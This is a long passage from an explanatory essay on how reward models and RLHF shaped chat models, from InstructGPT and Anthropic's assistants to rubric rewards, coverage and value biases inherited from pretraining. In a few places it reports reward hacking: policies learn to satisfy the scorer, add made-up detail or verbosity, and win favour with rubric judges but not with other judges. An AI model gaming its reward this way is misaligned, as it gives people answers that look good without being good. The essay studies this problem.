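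The best-known result is that labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The small model attempted what people asked for, which GPT-3 often did not, but this doesn't mean it was more capable. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, it got 55% of the questions right with no examples to follow, and GPT-3 got 78%.

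At equal size the preferences were stronger. All the models in this table have 175 billion parameters:

| Compared with | Labellers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt | 71% |
| The supervised model | 73% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79% |

FLAN and T0 are large collections of public language tasks, rewritten as instructions. Ouyang and colleagues trained one model on about a million examples from each collection. Both models did worse than the supervised model, which was trained on fewer than 13,000 demonstrations, probably because public collections favour tasks that a computer can mark and customers mostly wanted help with other kinds of tasks.

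InstructGPT also made things up less often than GPT-3 (21% of the time, compared with 41%) on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text. Labellers who hadn't produced any of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, so the policy hadn't just learned the quirks of a few people.

Some of the improvement reached tasks that the labellers had barely touched. More than 96% of the training data was in English. Given a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments. InstructGPT wrote the story. The French must have come from pretraining, and fine-tuning changed what the model did with it. (The same request in Swedish got a story mostly in English.)

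Labellers' preferences also affected the model's answers. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their instructions had encouraged labellers to favour humility, and that the reward model had therefore learned to reward hedging.

### Skills lost and mostly recovered

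Without the pretraining term, reinforcement learning damaged performance on several standard tests. These are the results for the 175-billion-parameter models with a few examples in the prompt, on scales where 100 is the maximum:

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised model | PPO | PPO with pretraining term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
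| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The pretraining term recovered most of the losses with little change in how much labellers liked the answers, and the name InstructGPT normally refers to this version. Ouyang and colleagues also tried strengthening the KL penalty on the smallest model, but even with its coefficient β at 100 times the usual value, the losses remained and the reward fell sharply. My guess is that this failed because the penalty only acts on responses to customers' prompts, few of which look like a reading test, but they didn't check this.

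### Anthropic's route

Anthropic, an AI company founded in 2021, began with an assistant that used no reward model. For *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues wrote about 4,600 words of imaginary conversations, 14 in number, between a person and a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. They put this text before the user's message, and the pretrained model continued the pattern. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the model often avoided helping with such requests anyway. Pretraining had evidently given the model a fairly complete idea of how such an assistant would behave.

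The prompt made small models worse at other tasks but left large ones about as good as before. To avoid using the prompt every time, Askell and colleagues trained the model to give the same next-token probabilities without it as with it. They called this context distillation, and it worked better than fine-tuning directly on the prompt's 14 conversations.

They also tested when learning from preferences works better than imitating good examples. On three tasks where answers range from worse to better, such as summarising, models trained on preferences were considerably more accurate, and the advantage tended to grow with model size. On six tasks with only two possible labels, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests, there was little difference. Chat answers presumably resemble summaries in this respect, since one correct explanation can be much better than another.

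Bai and colleagues then added a reward model and reinforcement learning, starting from the context-distilled model and using no human demonstrations. Their comparisons came from open-ended conversations in three rounds:

- The context-distilled model wrote the responses for 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.
- Best-of-n sampling, usually with n = 16, produced the responses for another 52,000 and 2,000.
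- Policies trained with RLHF wrote the responses for a final 22,000, all about helpfulness. The researchers retrained the reward model and the policies roughly every week for about five weeks.

Retraining is useful because a policy learns to write high-scoring responses, which are rare in early comparisons. To test whether it helped, Bai and colleagues trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with the same settings and about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each. One used comparisons from the first round only, and the other used an even mixture from all three rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so having people judge better responses helped even when the number of judgements stayed the same.

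The harmlessness data caused problems because crowdworkers had picked the more harmful response at each turn. The comparisons therefore contained many examples of what not to do but hardly any thoughtful replies to harmful requests. Some early policies recommended therapy to anyone who expressed even slight displeasure. Using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning partly fixed this.

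RLHF without a pretraining term improved results on most standard tests for models with 13 and 52 billion parameters, while the smaller models got worse. It isn't clear why a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 lost skills that a 52-billion-parameter model kept. The two teams used different data, starting models and test formats, and any of these could be responsible.

### ChatGPT and Llama 2

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to OpenAI (2022), it used the same methods as InstructGPT with changes to the data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogues. To collect data for the reward model, OpenAI picked random chatbot messages from conversations with trainers, sampled several alternatives for each, and had trainers rank them. It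 then ran PPO and repeated the process several times.

ChatGPT also started from a newer model, one from the GPT-3.5 series that finished training in early 2022. OpenAI gave no measurements separating this model's effect from those of the conversations and the reward model, but it did attribute some faults to particular stages of training. Trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough, which helped make ChatGPT verbose. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against. Supervised training could mislead the model because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, while the demonstrations reflected what the trainer knew.

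For its Llama 2 chat models, released in 2023, Meta put far more of the human effort into comparisons. It stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540, partly because the supervised model's answers were often already as good as the ones people wrote. It then collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches, or about 50 for every demonstration, and trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. In the first few rounds of RLHF, the largest model wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and Meta trained the chat models on those answers as if they were demonstrations, without using PPO.

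### How much of the work did the reward model do?

There is a good case that supervised tuning accounts for most of the change. GPT-3 could already write stories in French, and Anthropic's pretrained model could already act as an assistant, when given a small amount of text as demonstrations or a prompt. On this view, reinforcement learning only refines the result, and part of that refinement is just longer responses. Bai and colleagues wondered whether RLHF teaches new skills or just makes the model concentrate on some of the behaviours it already has.

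The InstructGPT preferences allow a rough estimate of how much supervised tuning and reinforcement learning each contributed to the improvement over GPT-3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, InstructGPT's 85% preference rate over GPT-3 corresponds to a score gap of 1.73, and its 73% rate over the supervised model corresponds to a gap of 1.01. The difference, 0.72, would be the contribution of supervised tuning. That is about two-fifths of the total gap, which leaves about three-fifths for reinforcement learning.

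I wouldn't rely on those fractions. The same arithmetic predicts that labellers would prefer InstructGPT to the FLAN model 87% of the time, but the measured figure was 78%. It also puts GPT-3 with worked examples slightly ahead of the supervised model, although labellers ranked the supervised model higher.

The comparison between the stages is also imperfect. Only 11% of the prompts for supervised tuning came from customers, while all the prompts for reinforcement learning and testing did. That put the supervised model at a disadvantage unrelated to how it learned. But the supervised model also benefited from the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues trained it for 16 epochs, even though its loss on held-out demonstrations stopped improving after one, because the reward model's scores and people's ratings continued to rise. They then used the reward model to choose the final version.

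The clearest evidence for a separate contribution comes from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to catch common misconceptions. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, the 175-billion-parameter models scored as follows:

| Model | True answers | True and informative answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28% | 25% |
| Supervised model | 52% | 27% |
| InstructGPT | 71% | 69% |

Supervised tuning produced many more true answers, but nearly all of the additional ones were uninformative. Reinforcement learning produced answers that were both true and useful. This suggests that, at least for the largest model, reinforcement learning was more than a minor refinement.

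The contribution of the dialogue format is the hardest to measure, because none of these teams compared a chat model with an otherwise identical one that answered single instructions. Anthropic's first assistant got the format from its prompt, and ChatGPT got it from conversations its trainers wrote, so neither needed a reward model to learn it. The format lets people ask follow-up questions and correct mistakes, which probably contributed a lot to ChatGPT's popularity.

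*Nemotron-Cascade*, a more recent paper by Wang, Lee and colleagues, suggests that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what is measured. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on responses from much stronger models, then trained it through several stages of reinforcement learning. Together, those stages raised its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by only 0.7 points, to 83.7, so the model had almost all of that knowledge before reinforcement learning began. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose by 5.9 points, to 89.5. The gains were much larger on Arena Hard, which tests the quality of chat answers (17.9 points, to 87.9), and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions (19.4 points, to 90.2).

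### Where reward models are used now

Reinforcement learning of chat models no longer depends only on learned reward models. In mathematics and programming, a short program can often check the answer or run the code, which provides what developers call a verifiable reward. *Nemotron-Cascade* checks mathematics with rules, tests code by running it, and keeps a learned reward model for general alignment with human preferences and for creative writing.

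Wang, Lee and colleagues do RLHF first, then train separately on following instructions, mathematics, code and software engineering. They found that RLHF greatly improved the model's reasoning as well as making its answers more pleasant, partly because its responses became less verbose. In this pipeline, RLHF with the reward model prepares the policy for training on rewards that a program can check.

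*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a trade-off between preference-based reward models and verifiable rewards. Preference-based reward models apply to almost any task, but they need preference data and their scores can be hard to explain. Verifiable rewards are reliable, but only where a program can check the outcome.

Written rubrics are meant to handle the cases in between. In the method that *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes, developers break quality into explicit criteria, a language model judges the response on each one, and a formula combines the verdicts into one reward. A rubric for the question about the sky might give 3 points for naming scattering as the cause, 4 for getting the wavelengths the right way round and 1 for using a single sentence. Answer A would get all 8 points and answer B would get 1. A fluent answer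 with the wavelengths reversed would get 4, if the judge knows enough physics to notice the error.

That last condition matters because rubrics are a form of AI feedback, in which a language model's judgment replaces a person's, so the reward can be no better than the judge. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* describes the method as strongly dependent on the verifier's quality.

Developers increasingly combine these signals. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites an experiment in which combining verifiable rewards for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the Chinese models Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 all use rubric-style criteria somewhere in their training or data preparation. GLM-5's criteria for chat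 and role-play include creativity, coherence and consistency over long conversations. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek-V4 combines rubric-guided data with a generative reward model, which outputs its evaluation as text. The developers only partly document these practices, so it's hard to tell how much of a current chat model's reward comes from each source.

Rubrics also don't fix the basic weakness of learned rewards, which is that the policy learns to satisfy the scorer. In one experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges using the rubric preferred the policy after reinforcement learning, even when a stronger model checked the criteria, but judges without the rubric preferred the model from before training.

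## Why does the capability of the starting model matter?

A reward model, like a judge with a rubric, can only reward what it can detect, which is one reason to build it from a capable language model. A more capable model can also produce better answers for people to compare and better behaviour for reinforcement learning to reinforce.

### What comparisons can't teach

The argument about the reward model's own weights has three premises and a conclusion:

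1. Whether a response is good often depends on whether its claims are true or its reasoning is valid.
2. A comparison records which response a labeller preferred, but not why.
3. A few tens of thousands of comparisons touch only a tiny fraction of the facts and arguments that will come up in new responses.
4. So a reward model can judge most new responses correctly only if its starting model already represents the relevant facts and can follow the reasoning.

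Suppose labellers consistently prefer explanations of the blue sky that correctly say shorter wavelengths scatter more than longer ones. If the starting model's hidden state already differs between true and false explanations, the reward model can learn to reward that difference, which may also help it score answers to a question about tides that no labeller saw. Otherwise, it can at best memorise that labellers prefer "shorter" to "longer" in answers about the sky.

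The first premise depends on the task. Ziegler and colleagues needed only 5,000 labels to teach a preference for happy text, which requires no knowledge of physics. The third is hard to dispute for general chat. But the conclusion is only that knowledge is necessary. The labels also have to favor true responses, and they often don't. Bai and colleagues didn't expect their crowdworkers, who often preferred responses containing links that didn't work, to do much fact-checking. A reward model could be able to detect fake links and still learn to give higher scores to responses with links.

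The election answer that their reward models misjudged shows how hard it is to tell these problems apart. It said that there are 270 electors in total, that each state has one for each of its members of the House of Representatives, leaving out the two for its senators, and that a candidate needs at least 250 to win. The real threshold is 270, so the answer had attached a familiar number to the wrong fact. A model with only a loose association between "270" and "electors" might well score it highly.

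But missing knowledge is only one possible explanation. The reward models may have represented the right numbers but learned from crowdworkers to score a thorough answer above "I don't know". The hand-written text was also unlike anything in their training data. On the full test that included this example, they chose the better response 86% of the time, and in all three of their confident mistakes they scored a polished, misleading answer above an honest but unhelpful one. Asking the starting model how many electors there are would help to show whether the reward models lacked the knowledge or had learned to reward the wrong things.

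A later experiment with language models as judges comes closer to isolating knowledge. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had analysts grade 1,200 responses to questions about mathematics, reasoning, business and finance. They then asked language models to grade the same responses, and split the results by whether each judge had answered the question correctly itself. The numbers below measure agreement with the analysts, and higher is better:

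| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Couldn't answer, no reference | Couldn't answer, human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.59 |

Three of these four judges did much worse on questions they couldn't answer, while Yi did poorly whether or not it could answer the question. The last column shows that most of the deficit disappeared once the judges had a correct answer to compare against, so they could grade but hadn't known the right answers. Giving GPT-4o its own answer as the reference barely helped, raising its agreement from 0.21 to 0.24. These judges were prompted, with no training on comparisons, but comparisons would be a very inefficient way to teach a model the missing answers.

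### Should the reward model know what the policy knows?

Meta started its reward models from chat model checkpoints so that both models would share the knowledge from pretraining. According to *Llama 2* (2023), this avoids an information mismatch that could lead the reward model to favour hallucinations.

Suppose a policy can explain scattering correctly, but the reward model lacks the knowledge to distinguish a correct explanation from a fluent, made-up one. Both get the same score, so training doesn't favour the correct explanation. If labellers also preferred detailed answers, made-up detail will raise the score, and the policy will learn to add it.

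The reverse mismatch seems much less harmful. A reward model that has more knowledge than the policy can give its false guesses low scores, and the policy can learn to guess less often. So the argument supports using a reward model with at least as much knowledge as the policy, which is a weaker requirement than starting both from the same model. Sharing a starting model also has a drawback, because the two will share mistakes. If pretraining left both with the same misconception, the policy will repeat it and the reward model will score it highly.

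*Llama 2* gives this reasoning for a design choice and doesn't isolate its effect. *RewardBench 2* (2025) provides some relevant evidence. It used a range of reward models to train a policy with PPO, and results dropped significantly when the reward model came from a different starting model than the policy, such as a Llama Instruct model paired with a Tulu policy. Results also dropped when the reward model had trained on different kinds of prompts from those used in PPO.

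This fits Meta's advice but only weakly supports its explanation. Tulu models are built on Llama, so the two probably shared most of their factual knowledge. The result may instead reflect a difference between the policy's writing style and the text the reward model was trained on. InstructGPT is also a partial counterexample, since its 6-billion-parameter reward model improved a 175-billion-parameter policy that surely had more knowledge. The reward model still predicted labellers' preferences well enough to be useful.

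### The answers people get to compare

A reward model learns from the responses that labellers see, and a weak model may never write a good one. Suppose labellers rank nine independent responses to each prompt. If a fraction p of the model's responses are good, the chance that a ranking contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)⁹.

For p = 1 in 10, this is 61%. For p = 1 in 1,000, it's about 1%. Teaching a reward model to tell one good response from another is harder still, because both have to appear in the same ranking. Over 33,000 prompts, the number InstructGPT used for its reward model, the expected counts are:

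| Share of responses that are good | Rankings with at least one | Rankings with at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 20,200 | 7,400 |
| 1 in 100 | 2,900 | 110 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 300 | 1 |

In the bottom row, nearly all the comparisons are between bad responses and worse ones. The reward model can still learn something from them, such as that answering the question is better than listing further questions. But if every explanation of the sky gets the physics wrong, labellers will choose based on tone or length, and the reward model will learn to score those. Giving the reward model better weights wouldn't fix this, because its data would still contain no comparisons between correct and incorrect physics.

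Developers can get better responses from the same model by sampling more of them. If 1 response in 100 is good, 16 samples will include a good one 15% of the time. With best-of-n sampling, labellers will see that response if the current reward model can pick it out. Bai and colleagues used best-of-n sampling, and then RLHF policies, to collect later rounds of comparisons. These rounds contained far more responses in the upper range of the reward model's scores than the first round did.

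Better responses were also harder to judge. The reward model trained on all three rounds agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of held-out pairs from the first round, 70% from the second and 67% from the third. Agreement may have fallen because good responses have similar scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, accuracies of 74% and 67% correspond to score gaps of about 1.0 and 0.7.

In Meta's results, reward model accuracy fell steeply as the two responses became more similar in quality. Labellers recorded how strongly they preferred one response, and the helpfulness reward model matched their choices on 80.7% of the helpfulness pairs where they rated one response significantly better. Its accuracy was 60.9% on pairs rated slightly better and 54.7%, not far above chance, on those rated negligibly better or unsure. Labellers also agreed with one another less on similar responses, so a better reward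 model could not close the whole gap. *Llama 2* argues that accuracy on clearly different pairs matters most for improving the chat model. That seems right early in training, but as the chat model improves, more of the remaining choices are between similar responses.

A dataset of comparisons goes out of date as the policy changes. Meta warned that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly once the policy produces responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, so it collected new comparisons with the latest chat models before each new round of tuning.

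The opposite mismatch can also occur. Almost all of Bai and colleagues' comparisons came from models with 52 billion parameters, but they also used the resulting reward models to train much smaller policies. Those policies improved, even at less than a fiftieth of the size, but their training was less stable, probably because small models' responses differed from those the reward model was trained on.

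### What the policy can reach

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of high-scoring responses that the policy has sampled. If the policy never samples a good response, even a perfect reward model will have no good response to score highly.

The KL penalty is a second reason the policy's starting point matters. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a response by about 3,000 if that response scores 0.8 higher than all the alternatives. The ideal policy would then write such a response 75% of the time if the reference model writes it once in 1,000 attempts, but only 0.3% of the time if the reference model writes it once in a million.

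Developers often use a lighter penalty, and sampling then limits training more than the penalty does. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the same score advantage would multiply the odds by e⁴⁰, enough to make almost any response dominate. But the run used only 256,000 responses, so one with a probability of one in a million would probably never have been sampled. Bai and colleagues set their coefficient to 0.001 and suspected they might not have needed the penalty at all.

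Theorists call the relevant property of the starting model its coverage. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen et al., 2025) defines this as the probability that a pretrained model places on high-quality responses, and argues that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for post-training and best-of-n sampling to succeed. Average next-token loss can be a poor guide to coverage, because a model can have a slightly better loss from predicting routine text well without being any more likely to produce a correct proof.

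Coverage can also change during training. Best-of-n always samples from the original model, while reinforcement learning samples from a policy that keeps changing. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) points out that it's unclear whether the policy keeps the coverage it started with. The policy could concentrate on decent responses early and stop producing the rare excellent ones before the reward has made them common.

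*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested the principle by training models to write a particular quotation. The starting models differed in how likely they were to write it, and the reward was sparse, with none given for near misses. Models with some initial probability of writing the quotation could learn to do so, while those without it, including an unmodified Qwen3 8B base model, failed completely.

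Training with a reward model is less demanding than this because every response gets a score. A policy can improve from bad answers to mediocre ones and then to good ones, without having to produce a good one at the start. What it learns on one prompt can also help on others. But this only works if the reward model ranks the intermediate answers correctly, which depends on its capability and on the responses it was trained on.

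### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

If reinforcement learning only made existing behaviour more frequent, the starting model would limit what the policy could learn to do. Most of the evidence on this question comes from tasks where a program checks the answer, but the policy learns from its own samples in the same way when a reward model scores them.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems for which a small Qwen model's preferred answer was wrong before a short period of reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When answers were sampled at random from the original model, it solved these problems 23.5% of the time on a single try, and it solved all 29 when given 64 tries at each. The short training had made the model reliable at something it could already do, although longer training also produced modest improvements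 in reasoning.

*KARL* (2026) reports a different pattern for an agent trained on knowledge tasks. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, the agent did better with two attempts than its starting model did with sixteen. The researchers take this as evidence that the training taught new capabilities. However, sixteen attempts would usually miss a solution that the starting model can already produce once in 200 tries.

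One way to reconcile these results is to consider tasks with many steps. If a solution needs ten steps and the policy gets each right half the time, it succeeds in about 1 attempt in 1,000. Practice on easier problems might raise its accuracy on each step to 90%, and it would then succeed in about 35% of attempts. The policy could already get each step right some of the time, but it produced the full solution so rarely that we could hardly call it an existing ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new lines of reasoning in this way, from smaller tasks that the model can already solve.

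According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), it is unresolved whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only draws out those it already has. The survey suggests that the answer depends on how close a task is to the limit of the starting model's competence. Reinforcement learning mostly selects among things the model can already do when a task is well within that limit, but may produce new behaviour when a task is near it. Either way, a more capable starting model helps because more tasks are within its reach.

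### Is judging easier than generating?

If judging an answer takes much less ability than writing it, a reward model could supervise a policy more capable than itself, and the capability of its starting model would matter less. Leike and colleagues based their research programme on a version of this assumption.

There is good reason to believe that evaluating an answer is generally easier than generating one. According to *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), generating an answer means searching a vast space of possibilities, while evaluating means looking at one candidate. Anyone who can check answers can also produce them by proposing candidates until one passes, so the difference between the two abilities is the amount of searching required. For chat answers, however, the check is only an approximate judgement of quality, so selecting with it raises the average quality of the output without guaranteeing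 that any particular answer is correct.

Experiments on factual knowledge also support the assumption. For *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and fine-tuned eight open models on sentences stating them. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it, and for a while some recognised facts well but almost never recalled them. When training continued on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern on real data, including old basketball scores and stock index prices.

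In the same experiments, when the researchers changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one. Generating the current answer would then be easier than scoring it, because a reward model built on such a model would presumably have trouble preferring the current answer to the outdated one.

A language model can learn to judge solutions to a computational problem without learning to produce them, even when the same network is both policy and reward model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) showed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one can be extremely hard. The paper trained language models to judge routes using the reward implied by their own probabilities,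 as in DPO. The models learned to judge accurately but still couldn't produce valid routes.

But few chat questions are like finding a Hamiltonian cycle, where an answer is much easier to check than to produce. Checking a number in a business calculation usually means doing the calculation again. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compared three abilities in models of different sizes on MMLU-Pro, a test of college-level knowledge, and MATH, a set of competition problems. Choosing the right answer from a list was much easier than producing it. Verifying a single answer was nearly as hard as producing one, and smaller models were worse at verifying than at answering.

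The labeller's task resembles choosing from a list because both answers are in view. A scalar reward model scores each response separately, so its task is closer to answering without a list of options, which is harder.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this relationship on a larger scale, with 15 language models that solved problems and judged one another's solutions. On medium-difficulty problems in mathematics and general knowledge, a judge's accuracy rose almost linearly with its own ability to solve problems, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65% even for more capable judges, where guessing would give 50%. This may be because the judges, as their written reasoning shows, often worked out their own answer first and compared it with the one they were judging, so a judge that got the problem wrong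 would reject a correct solution.

More capable policies also make mistakes that are harder to catch. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 17% of those written by the newer Qwen3 32B. Strong models tend to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it, so their solutions contain fewer of the contradictions and obvious slips that reveal weak models' errors.

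These judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which a scalar reward model can't do, so their results may overstate how well a scalar reward model would do on problems that take several steps. Judging an answer seems easier than writing one when recognizing a good answer is enough or when there is a quick way to check it, and a reward model can then be somewhat less capable than its policy. When checking means solving the problem again, the advantage mostly disappears. This happens with many of the questions on which users most want the reward model to be right, and the problem gets worse as the policy improves.

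### Values that come with the weights

A reward model also inherits unintended preferences from its starting model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading public reward models, some built on Meta's Llama models and some on Google's Gemma. They had each one score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then checked how the models ranked words from two lists that psychologists use to study values. One list covers agency, or individual achievement (success, skills), and the other covers communion, or relationships (love, friends).

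Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those built on Gemma did. The pattern reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing ever, so word familiarity alone doesn't explain it. The differences were of medium size, but they appeared at the top of the rankings, where they would affect a policy most. The ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of five communion words and no agency words for Gemma, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama.

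Public reward models differ in their training data as well as their starting models, so this comparison alone couldn't identify the cause. Christian and colleagues followed up by checking the probabilities that a small Llama model and a small Gemma model gave to the same words, and found the same split in both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions. They then trained their own reward models from the two instruction-tuned models, using identical comparisons, settings and Bradley–Terry loss.

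The split appeared again between the reward models built on Llama and Gemma. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Changing the source of the comparisons made little difference. Using more of them helped, but it took roughly 100,000 or more to largely remove the gap. Reward models built on Qwen favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma's, and they still differed from both of the others after training on 100,000 comparisons.

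The argument about knowledge offers a plausible explanation. Few comparisons depend on whether freedom matters more than love, so the labels contain little information about it. The reward model still has to score both words, and it relies on what the starting model associated with them. A pretrained model is a useful starting point because it can generalise beyond the labels, but the same ability also carries its other tendencies into the reward model.

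One-word answers are a narrow test, and a gap in word rankings doesn't show how much a full conversation would change. The controlled experiments also covered only models of 2 and 3 billion parameters. But there is no sign that larger models avoid the problem. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities of "Freedom" and "Love" across 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma chat models, and found the split in every pairing. It generally grew with model size. A more capable starting model may therefore have learned more about what people value and still be no more neutral.

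A policy can also inherit bias directly from its starting model, rather than through the reward model. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on sentences that paired 76 occupations with male and female terms, and found no substantial gender bias in the scores. But the gender biases of their trained policies correlated very strongly with those of the language models from which training started. When a reward model scores two ways of finishing a sentence equally, its scores don't push the policy away from the one it was already more likely to produce.

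## How much do size and pretraining raise a reward model's accuracy?

Several teams have measured how much starting from a larger or more extensively pretrained model raises a reward model's pairwise accuracy. This is the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response labelled as better.

### Doubling the model and doubling the data

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 of their comparisons of Reddit summaries. Doubling the model's size added about 1.8 percentage points of accuracy, and doubling the data added about 1.1. Over the full ranges, size added roughly 11 points and data added roughly 3.

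A trend like this has to flatten eventually because the labels are noisy. On one set of summary comparisons, two labellers preferred the same summary 69% of the time. If each labeller independently makes the majority's choice with probability p, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.69 when p is about 0.81. Even a perfect predictor of the majority would therefore match a single labeller at most about 81% of the time. On the same comparisons, the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model matched single labellers 66% of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter one 71%. At 1.8 points per doubling of model size, the larger model would reach 81% after five or six more doublings.

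Bai and colleagues covered a wider range, with seven models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They found roughly log-linear trends in both size and data, meaning that each doubling adds about the same number of points. For the helpfulness comparisons alone, they fitted

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000),

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. Whatever the base of the logarithm, doubling the data is worth about twice as much as doubling the model, which reverses the result for summaries. With natural logarithms, doubling the data adds 1.0 point and doubling the model adds 0.5, so a model 4,000 times larger gains only about 6 points.

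Differences between the tasks may explain the reversal. Open-ended chat covers many more subjects than summaries of Reddit posts, so reward models probably learned more from additional comparisons. The chat labels were also noisier, which shrinks every measured gain. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time, compared with 77% for researchers and labellers in Stiennon and colleagues' study.

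The trends had exceptions. When Bai and colleagues trained their own models on the summary comparisons, the models' behaviour changed sharply between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, and no simple formula fitted the results. They suspected this was connected to the 6-billion-parameter model that had written the summaries.

A larger reward model could also learn one standard with less damage to another, a benefit that average accuracy doesn't measure. Bai and colleagues trained on helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons together and multiplied the weight on harmlessness by ten. The error rate on helpfulness rose by 7.4% for the smallest model but only 1.5% for the largest.

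### What the larger models can detect

Stiennon and colleagues also tested their reward models on pairs of summaries in which one was better by design. The numbers show how often each reward model gave the better summary the higher score:

| Better summary | Worse summary | 1.3B | 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Same summary with people's roles reversed | 92.9% | 97.2% |
| Summary after a small improving edit | Summary before the edit | 79.4% | 82.8% |
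| Three random sentences from the post | The same sentences shuffled | 60.8% | 76.1% |
| Reference summary of an embarrassing story | Same summary plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |
| The post's title | The title repeated twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |

Reversing the roles changes few words, so to detect this a reward model has to represent who did what to whom. The smaller model could already do so most of the time. When edits improved a summary, the larger model chose the edited version about as often as a separate group of people, who chose it 84.1% of the time. The larger model was also much better at recognising that a request for advice doesn't belong at the end of a story whose author didn't ask for any.

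The last row shows the opposite trend. The larger model was worse at penalising a repeated title, which adds only length. Both models also had a more general weakness for length. In a slightly different analysis of the edits, when the edit made the summary shorter, people chose the improved version 76% of the time, the smaller reward model 64% and the larger one 66%. The larger model had five times as many parameters but was only slightly less biased towards length. The models probably learned this bias from the comparisons they were trained on.

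### An extra stage of pretraining

In Askell and colleagues' experiments, learning from preferences increasingly outperformed imitation as models got larger, mainly on tasks where answers range from worse to better. On right-or-wrong tasks, larger models improved about as much through imitation as through preferences.

Their experiment with Python code suggests a reason. They trained one set of models to imitate functions that passed their tests and another to score passing functions above failing ones. Each model then ranked 100 new attempts at a function. The imitation models ranked by average token probability, and their top choices were correct about as often as the scoring models'. The starting models had been pretrained on a lot of Python, so they may already have assigned working code a higher probability. Imitating summaries of mixed quality doesn't give a model this advantage.

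Askell and colleagues also added a stage called preference model pretraining between ordinary pretraining and training on human comparisons. The model learned from millions of pairs built from Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments and Wikipedia edits reverted as suspected vandalism. The aim was to teach it general differences between better and worse text, so that it would need fewer expensive human comparisons afterwards. With 500 comparisons in the final stage, this clearly helped models above about a billion parameters but not smaller ones. With 5,000 comparisons, the benefit for large models was smaller.

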